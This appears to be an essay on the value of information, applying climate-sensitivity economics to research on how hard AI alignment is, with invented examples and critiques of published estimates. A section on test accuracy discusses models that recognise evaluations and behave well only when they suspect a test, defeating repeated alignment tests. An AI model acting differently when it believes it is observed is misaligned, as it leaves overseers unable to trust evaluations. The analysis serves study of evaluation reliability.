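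Whether the real world is past the peak depends largely on the discount rate. Smith and colleagues let emission cuts deepen by at most 15 percentage points every three years. At Nordhaus's discount rate, the planner's best emissions still vary with the climate, especially late in the century. In their scenarios for 2°C and 1.5°C, which use rates of about 1.4% and 0.6%, every run starts by cutting emissions as fast as the model allows. At those rates, a better estimate of ECS wouldn't change the planner's initial cuts, but it would help later in deciding how much carbon dioxide to remove from the air.

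### Climate sensitivity compared with damages

A comparison by Bjordal and colleagues also bears on the old finding that knowing damages is worth much more than knowing ECS. They combined two damage functions with two climate models, one with an ECS of 2.5°C and one with 5.3°C. Switching damage functions changed the loss of global productivity by 2100 only slightly more than switching climate models did. Yohe's ratio of 28 to 1 in favour of damages came largely from giving damages a far wider range than ECS. If the two ranges were as similar as in the newer comparison, the simple formula would give them about equal value.

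That conclusion applies to the world as a whole. In the same calculations, Russia gains from warming under every combination of climate model and damage function, India and Sudan always lose, and Germany may gain or lose depending on which combination is right. Governments bargaining over emissions would therefore value the same discovery very differently, which a model with a single planner cannot show.

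### Extreme climate sensitivity and risk aversion

The satellite results depend only modestly on high values of ECS. In the cloud study, a trigger in 2035 means that ECS is above about 5.9°C, which has a probability of about 10% in the distribution used. These cases contribute $3.6 trillion of the $19.9 trillion at a 3% discount rate, or 18%. Leaving them out would change the result far less than moving the discount rate by one percentage point. Results depend much more on high values in models where the planner sees a small chance of an ECS above 10°C.

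Aversion to risk usually raises the price of carbon. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) modified DICE to include uncertain economic growth and a planner as averse to risk as investors appear to be. The social cost of carbon for 2005 rose from about $37 to $61 per tonne of carbon, and to $125 when they added the risk of an irreversible change in the climate. They suggest using their model to find out which scientific studies would reduce policymakers' uncertainty most cheaply.

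The effect of risk aversion on the value of information is less clear. A cautious planner has more to gain from both good and bad news, but also cuts emissions more in advance and may already be close to the limit of what can be cut. Even the effect on the carbon price can reverse. Cai reports that when economic growth is the only risk, greater risk aversion lowers the price if people are very willing to shift consumption between periods, and raises it if they are not.

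### Why a wide range of carbon prices is not a value of information

Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about the climate alone changes the social cost of carbon by a factor of about five, but only in their 1.5°C scenario. The factor is also smaller at higher discount rates, so it is not a general measure of what climate research is worth.

| Scenario | Discount rate | Median social cost of carbon, per tonne | Middle 90% of runs |
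|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's preferences | 3.1% | $26 | $15 to $44 |
| Well below 2°C | 1.4% | $439 | $237 to $934 |
| 1.5°C | 0.6% | $1,759 | $821 to $4,434 |

Smith and colleagues chose the two lower rates only to reach the temperature goals, and do not argue that they are economically justified. Even so, the table helps show how much climate uncertainty matters relative to other assumptions. The median is 68 times as large in the bottom scenario as in the top one, although the lower scenarios also assume smaller emissions of other gases.

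The range of prices does not measure the value of information, because the planner in every run already knows the climate's sensitivity. The same is true of the emissions paths from those runs. Even when prices vary widely, not knowing the sensitivity can cause only a small loss if the best decision is similar in every case.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the range of carbon prices can be. Suppose, as for Hope's estimate, that each extra $10 on the carbon price cuts emissions by a billion tonnes a year. With Nordhaus's preferences, the range in the table corresponds to a standard deviation of about $9 per tonne, and a planner who ignores it loses about $4 billion a year. For the 1.5°C scenario the standard deviation is about $1,100, and the same formula gives a loss of $60 trillion a year, nearly half of world output. That figure is absurd, because an error of $1,100 would change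 emissions by 110 billion tonnes a year, far more than the world emits. In the early years of that scenario every run makes the same cuts, so better knowledge of the climate would change nothing and the correct loss is zero, even though the scenario has by far the widest range of carbon prices.

The discount rate may also determine which physical quantity is most worth measuring. At 3.1%, the social cost of carbon in these runs correlates more strongly with the cooling effect of aerosols than with ECS (−0.64 against 0.51). At 0.6%, the order reverses (−0.59 against 0.74). The aerosol effect strongly predicts warming this century, while much of the harm from a high ECS comes later and carries much weight only at a low discount rate. Smith and colleagues add that the aerosol effect may be easier to pin down than ECS. For a government that discounts at 3% or more, studying aerosols could be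 the better use of research money.

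## What a dollar figure for research into alignment difficulty would require

Alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Researchers disagree widely about how hard it is, and the answer affects how quickly companies should build more capable systems. As with emissions, people have to decide how much to spend on caution before they know how large the danger is. An economist could therefore use the same formula to price research that settles the question sooner.

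No published study appears to have estimated the dollar value of research into alignment difficulty. The one figure in circulation comes from an undated wiki page, *Expected Value of AI Safety Research*, which puts the value of resolving alignment difficulty at $1 to 10 billion and gives no method. The same page values preventing a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion to $100,000 trillion. Even its lowest assumptions (a 1% chance of catastrophe, which research reduces by a twentieth) make safety research worth $500 billion. The two figures don't contradict each other, because learning how hard a problem is can be worth much less than solving it, but the page doesn't explain how they are related. The $1 to 10 billion figure is best treated as a guess.

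A real estimate would need seven inputs. Economists have some version of each for the climate, though they dispute several of them.

| Input | Climate sensitivity | Alignment difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable definition | Warming in °C from a doubling of carbon dioxide | Several proposals, no agreed unit |
| A probability distribution | Published ranges and distributions | Opinion surveys on related questions |
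| Decisions that would change | How far to cut emissions | How fast to develop AI, how much to spend on safety, whether to stop |
| The loss under each decision | Damage functions and abatement costs | Official values of a life, rough guesses at the cost of delay |
| A discount rate | Disputed, mostly 1 to 5% | The same dispute |
| How far research results track the truth | Error formulas for instruments, Bayesian models | Theoretical models, but error rates mostly unknown |
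| A baseline policy | Best hedge or business as usual | Depends on a few companies and governments |

### Defining difficulty and putting odds on it

*Understanding how hard alignment is*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a ratio of two time spans. The first is how many years humanity would need to build aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, and the second is how many years AGI will take in the world as it is. The post estimates that the views of researchers who dismiss the problem imply a ratio of about 1, those of the leading AI companies 1.1 to 1.5, and those of many researchers at pessimistic institutes 2 or more.

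The ratio is easy to grasp, but it can change even if the problem stays equally hard. If AGI is ten years away and safety would take five years longer, the ratio is 1.5. If AGI is two years away and safety would still take five years longer, the ratio is 3.5. Nobody can observe the numerator, because it is how long safety would take if everyone waited.

Another approach is an ordered scale of difficulty. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* builds on Chris Olah's account of how the team at the AI company Anthropic thinks about the problem. The possibilities run from "very easy" to "impossible". Such a scale helps people say where they disagree, but it can't be used in a calculation until someone assigns a risk of catastrophe to each level under each policy.

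The economist Li Gan offers the closest counterpart to ECS in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which measures difficulty by how much a month of safety research reduces the later risk of catastrophe. Like ECS, this measure is a single number linking a cause to an effect, so it can go straight into a model. Gan fitted it to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that fit, a month of research at a company's usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later risk, and a year removes 64%. Gan notes that nobody has measured the real figure.

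The older *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a far lower guess, that a year of alignment research would reduce the risk from 50% to about 49%, or by 2% of its starting level. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in circumstances, because Gan's scenario begins when AI can already automate software engineering, and safety research may be more productive by then. Still, the two guesses differ by a factor of about 30, whereas the ends of the IPCC's very likely range for ECS differ by a factor of 2.5.

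Surveys don't supply the missing distribution. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI. 36% said "harder" and 21% "much harder". These answers compare alignment with other problems but don't give the probability that a particular amount of research will be enough to solve it.

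### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if AI is developed at full speed and 2% if it is developed slowly. If it is easy, there is no risk at either speed. Going slowly costs $10 trillion in delayed benefits, and the government values avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. Losses are in trillions of dollars.

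| Policy | Loss if alignment is hard | Loss if it is easy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Slow | 30 | 10 | 16 |
| Slow only if alignment is hard | 30 | 0 | 9 |

Without more information, the government should go slowly. Perfect information lowers its expected loss from $16 trillion to $9 trillion, so it is worth $7 trillion. All of that value comes from the 70% chance that the delay is needless, in which case avoiding it saves $10 trillion.

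A larger stake does not raise the value of the information. Even if a catastrophe counted as $10,000 trillion, the government would go slowly without the information, and having it would save only the needless delay. If the stake is below $125 trillion, going slowly isn't worth its cost even if alignment is hard, so the information is worth nothing. Above $125 trillion, its value rises with the stake, reaching $7 trillion when the stake is about $417 trillion. Beyond that, the value stays the same.

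If developers would otherwise never slow down, the information appears to be worth 30 − 9 = $21 trillion. This figure does grow with the assumed loss from a catastrophe, reaching $237 trillion when that loss is $10,000 trillion. As with the climate estimates that assume business as usual, most of the value comes from acting. Slowing down would save $14 trillion of the $21 trillion even without the information.

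An overall probability of catastrophe is not enough to calculate any of this. Gan lists several such probabilities, including 75% in the AI Futures Project's scenario of full-speed development, 25% by 2100 from a group of forecasters, and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The example implies 3% at full speed, but the same 3% can arise in other ways:

| Why the risk at full speed is 3% | Risk if development is slow | Value of perfect information |
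|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows that the risk is 3% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 30% chance that alignment is hard, with a 10% risk if so | 2% if hard | $7 trillion |
| 3% chance that alignment is very hard, with certain catastrophe if so | 20% if very hard | $9.7 trillion |

Going slowly has the same expected benefit in all three rows, but the value of learning more ranges from nothing to nearly the full cost of the delay. Surveys would therefore need a separate question about how difficult alignment is.

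Two levels of difficulty may also be too few. In Gan's model, slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models. In that case, one set of limits on how companies use their computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. *Understanding how hard alignment is* argues that if alignment is out of reach for 50 years, governments should try to halt AGI development for the long term instead of aiming for a delay. On either view, a delay is most useful when alignment is hard but solvable. If a delay could not help in a third of the example's hard cases, perfect information would be worth $8 trillion instead of $7 trillion, and more if a halt were a realistic option.

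### How accurate a test would have to be

Real research can give the wrong answer. Suppose a test of alignment wrongly passes 30% of hard cases and wrongly fails 10% of easy ones, and the government goes slowly only after a fail. Compared with always going slowly, the government avoids the delay in 90% of easy cases, which saves 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = $6.3 trillion. But it goes at full speed in 30% of hard cases. Each of those mistakes costs $70 trillion, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.3 × 70 = $6.3 trillion. This cancels the saving, so the test is worth nothing.

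Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A pass lowers the chance that alignment is hard from 30% to 12.5%. Slowing down is worth its cost above 12.5% and breaks even at exactly 12.5%, so even a pass gives the government no reason to speed up.

Cutting the wrong passes from 30% to 10% makes the test worth $4.2 trillion. Eliminating the wrong fails instead would make it worth only $0.7 trillion, because a needless delay costs much less than a missed danger. Although the original test was worth nothing under the earlier assumptions, it would be worth $14 trillion to a government that would otherwise never slow down.

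Contrary to the usual intuition, an imperfect test becomes less valuable as the assumed cost of a catastrophe rises. With a 10% rate for both kinds of error, the test is worth $4.2 trillion if a catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion, $1.8 trillion if it costs $2,000 trillion, and nothing if it costs more than $2,750 trillion. Above that threshold, the government goes slowly whatever the result, because a wrong pass would be too costly.

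Repeating a test helps if its errors are independent. Two independent versions of the original test would both pass a hard case only 9% of the time. If the government went at full speed only after two passes, the pair would be worth $3.8 trillion, even though each test alone is worth nothing. Errors in satellite measurements shrink over a long record for a similar reason. But if the same flaw causes both wrong passes, the second test adds nothing.

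Current AI models may have such a flaw. In November 2026, according to the news site Help Net Security, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, developers could run any number of tests it recognises without finding the flaw.

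If models in hard cases recognise the better test 22% of the time and then behave well, it wrongly passes about 30% of hard cases instead of 10%, and is again worth nothing. It is pessimistic to assume that recognition always changes behaviour, since a model can mention that it might be in a test and behave no differently. Developers would need to measure both how often models suspect a test and how often that suspicion changes their behaviour.

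Progress on easier problems might also be evidence of how hard alignment is. A reply to *Understanding how hard alignment is* describes the strategy implicit in Olah's account as solving the easy parts, moving on to harder ones, and judging the difficulty from the rate of progress. The reply objects that this works only if researchers can tell whether they have really solved a problem, and if no single missing piece can block the rest. Climate scientists have a similar difficulty when they infer ECS from this century's temperatures. The post itself suggests, more optimistically, that some of the feared failures may appear in small, less capable systems, so learning that alignment is hard could be much easier than solving it.

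### Learning from use instead of tests

Economists disagree about whether it is better to learn about AI's harms before people adopt it or by letting them adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. In their numerical example:

- The chance that a disaster is coming is 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average.
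- A disaster causes yearly damage of one to five times the output of each sector that uses the technology, and half of those sectors cannot switch back.
- The discount rate is 4%.

Each year without a disaster makes the planner slightly more confident. By Bayes' rule, the 20% probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old technology. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

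The planner in the model can't speed up the learning, so the model doesn't put a dollar value on research. An economist could extend it by adding a second planner who learns the truth at the start, as in the PRICE runs for climate sensitivity. The time scale would also need to change, since decades of quiet observation are no help if the dangerous period lasts 18 months, as it does in Gan's scenario.

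Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that much depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". The alternative is learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

In an example with invented numbers, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it also does damage of 5 in each period. The second period is given 0.9 times the weight of the first. If nobody can learn anything, adoption is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 20%. Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and that society can withdraw it if it is. At a 30% chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.5, but the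 second has an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Adopting AI to learn whether it is harmful is therefore worthwhile, and remains so up to a 32% chance of harm.

That argument requires adoption to be reversible. When it isn't, Gans finds that a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly, while one who expects it to be harmful may still want some early adoption to learn from. Neither case covers extinction, since nobody would be left to use what was learned. Learning by doing is therefore a reasonable way to study misinformation or lost jobs, but research on the worst outcomes has to rely on laboratories. Gans notes that lab results are useful only if the process under study works the same way in the real world. That condition fails if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

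### The nearest thing to a price

Gan's model shows what a regulator could gain from knowing how productive safety research is. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Before knowing how well safety research works, the regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month across three companies. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Without regulation, development from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts takes 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe.

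Without safety research, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of the fitted figure, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

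Gan's solution is to do safety research first and then develop more capable models on the original schedule, delayed by up to a year. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the later development needs a smaller share of it. The cost to customers depends on which low levels of productivity the regulator can rule out.

| Productivity the regulator can rule out | Lowest cost found, as a share of five years of AI services |
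|---|---|
| Anything below half the fitted figure | No policy keeps both promises |
| Anything below 69% of it | 13% |
| Anything below the fitted figure | 4.1% |

Better evidence could therefore save customers 8.9% of five years of AI services. That saving overstates the value of the information because the cheaper policy is also more dangerous. If the true productivity equals the fitted figure, the cheaper policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 2% under the more expensive one. The saving justifies the extra six percentage points of risk only if five years of AI services are worth at least two thirds as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth $1,000 trillion, the services would have to be worth about $670 trillion, which is more than five years of world output.

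Climate models with a fixed temperature limit have the same problem. A regulator who counted the remaining risk as a cost might use better evidence to choose a safer policy instead of a cheaper one. Gan deliberately reports the loss of services and the risk separately. The method also requires a guarantee at every productivity the regulator can't rule out, so it needs no probability distribution but can't produce an expected value.

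### Pricing extinction and delay

American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income for the average American. In the main case, Jones assumes that AI carries a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

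That share looks too high for a 1% risk. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about 0.4 years' income, since Jones values the life remaining after ten years at about 120 years of today's income. The model appears to count one year of spending but ten years of protection. When all ten years of spending are counted, the best share to spend is zero for a 1% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and 15.8% for a 10% risk.

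These higher risks match the survey medians of 5 and 10%, so Jones's case for large spending can still hold after the correction if the surveys are right. But Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the survey questions took the perspective of people worried about extinction.

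Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. This wide spread, like the one in the climate runs by Smith and colleagues, is not an estimate of the value of information.

Jones's model can produce a dollar figure, however, if we invent a distribution for alignment difficulty and count the full cost of spending. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and there are equal odds that spending can eliminate at most 20% of it, because alignment is hard, or at most 80%, because alignment is easier. A planner who doesn't know which case is true spends 15.8% of income, while one who knows spends 5.9% in the hard case and 20.8% in the easier one. Knowing is worth about a third of a year's consumption per person, or roughly $6 trillion for the United States. If the country would otherwise spend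 nothing, the same knowledge appears to be worth nearly eight times as much.

In the earlier example, a finding that alignment is hard justified more caution, but here it justifies spending less, because the money achieves less. An estimate therefore has to specify whether "hard" means more dangerous or less responsive to effort.

The dollar value of preventing extinction is very uncertain. At $10 million per life, the world's eight billion people give a total of $80,000 trillion, 80 times the figure in the example. Using a lower value for lives in poorer countries would reduce the total, while counting future people would raise it. Giving weight to one future generation, equal in size to the present one, raises Jones's estimate of optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments don't need to settle how much future generations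 count, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes. They add that democratic governments could not base policy on the full value of the distant future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

Lashkari raises a more basic doubt about whether extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. The $10 million figure reflects how people trade money against small risks to their own lives when the rest of society carries on. It may be a poor measure of the loss of everyone at once. It also leaves out catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power.

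The cost of delay has received less attention, although it determines the $7 trillion in the example. In Jones's earlier work on growth and extinction, accepting a fairly large risk can be worthwhile if AI raises growth to 10% a year and also lengthens lives, which implies that delay is very expensive. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Lashkari doubts that safety spending and the pace of development are separate choices, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development.

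Discounting matters less for AI than for the climate if the danger is close. Jones discounts welfare by about 1% a year, Gan discounts AI services by 3%, and Acemoglu and Lensman use 4%. At these rates, a loss ten years away would count for 90%, 74% or 68% of its value.

### Who would act on the answer

A few companies and governments control the pace of advanced AI development, so fewer people would have to respond to the research than in climate policy. But those companies and governments may not share the public's view of the evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that developers are more optimistic than society about the harms of their products. Taxes on expected harm then fail, because the regulator can't observe what developers believe. The paper's solution is for the regulator to first decide whether to allow a full release or require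 a trial with a limited number of users, and then use the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it.

In this model the trial may produce no information, and even when it produces some, some uncertainty remains. This is more realistic than assuming a perfect discovery. But the model also assumes a regulator able and willing to withdraw a system, an assumption that climate policy has so far failed to meet.

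Guerreiro and colleagues do give one encouraging example. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations to learn about the risks before making it widely available. The main concern was the model's hacking ability, so the example shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a product, but not that it would slow down for years because of a finding about alignment.

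Competition makes a long delay harder. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Understanding how hard alignment is* therefore argues that evidence of difficulty must convince companies and governments, and each must know that the others accept it. A discovery known to only one company might change very little.

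In the example, if developers would otherwise never slow down and have a one in three chance of responding to bad news, the apparent value of perfect information falls from $21 trillion to $7 trillion. If they always respond but rivals undo half the reduction in risk, the value falls to $9 trillion.

### Whether to attempt a figure

Companies and governments already choose how fast to develop AI, and every choice implies some view of the odds and the costs. A calculation makes those views explicit. Despite the objections to Jones's method, Lashkari praises the attempt and urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

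Trying to estimate a figure can also show that some of the missing inputs aren't needed. If a government would go slowly without more research, the value of perfect information is the probability that alignment is easy multiplied by the cost of going slowly. This gives an upper limit on the value of research without putting a price on extinction.

But even this limit is very loose. If the chance that alignment is easy is between 10% and 90%, and the cost of going slowly is between $1 trillion and $100 trillion, the limit is between $0.1 trillion and $90 trillion. *Understanding how hard alignment is* describes much of the uncertainty as Knightian, meaning that nobody has a sound basis for assigning odds. If so, averaging over invented odds gives false precision. The climate estimates differ enormously even though they concern a quantity with an agreed definition and a long record of measurements.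 People can also repeat a single number without its assumptions, as they already do with the wiki's $1 to 10 billion.

The objection is convincing against a single headline figure, but less so against calculating what would have to be true for research to be worth its cost. If a catastrophe is counted as a $1,000 trillion loss, reducing the share of hard cases that a test wrongly passes from 30% to 10% is worth $4.2 trillion, far more than any plausible research budget. If the loss is $80,000 trillion, the same improvement is worth nothing to a government that hedges, because it would ignore a pass unless the test wrongly passed fewer than about one in 300 hard cases.

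The error rate of alignment tests is therefore probably the best input to measure first. Researchers could start by deliberately training models to have known flaws and counting how many pass the tests, which doesn't require agreement on the price of extinction or the odds that alignment is hard. They would still have to show that the result applies to more capable models with flaws that nobody introduced on purpose.
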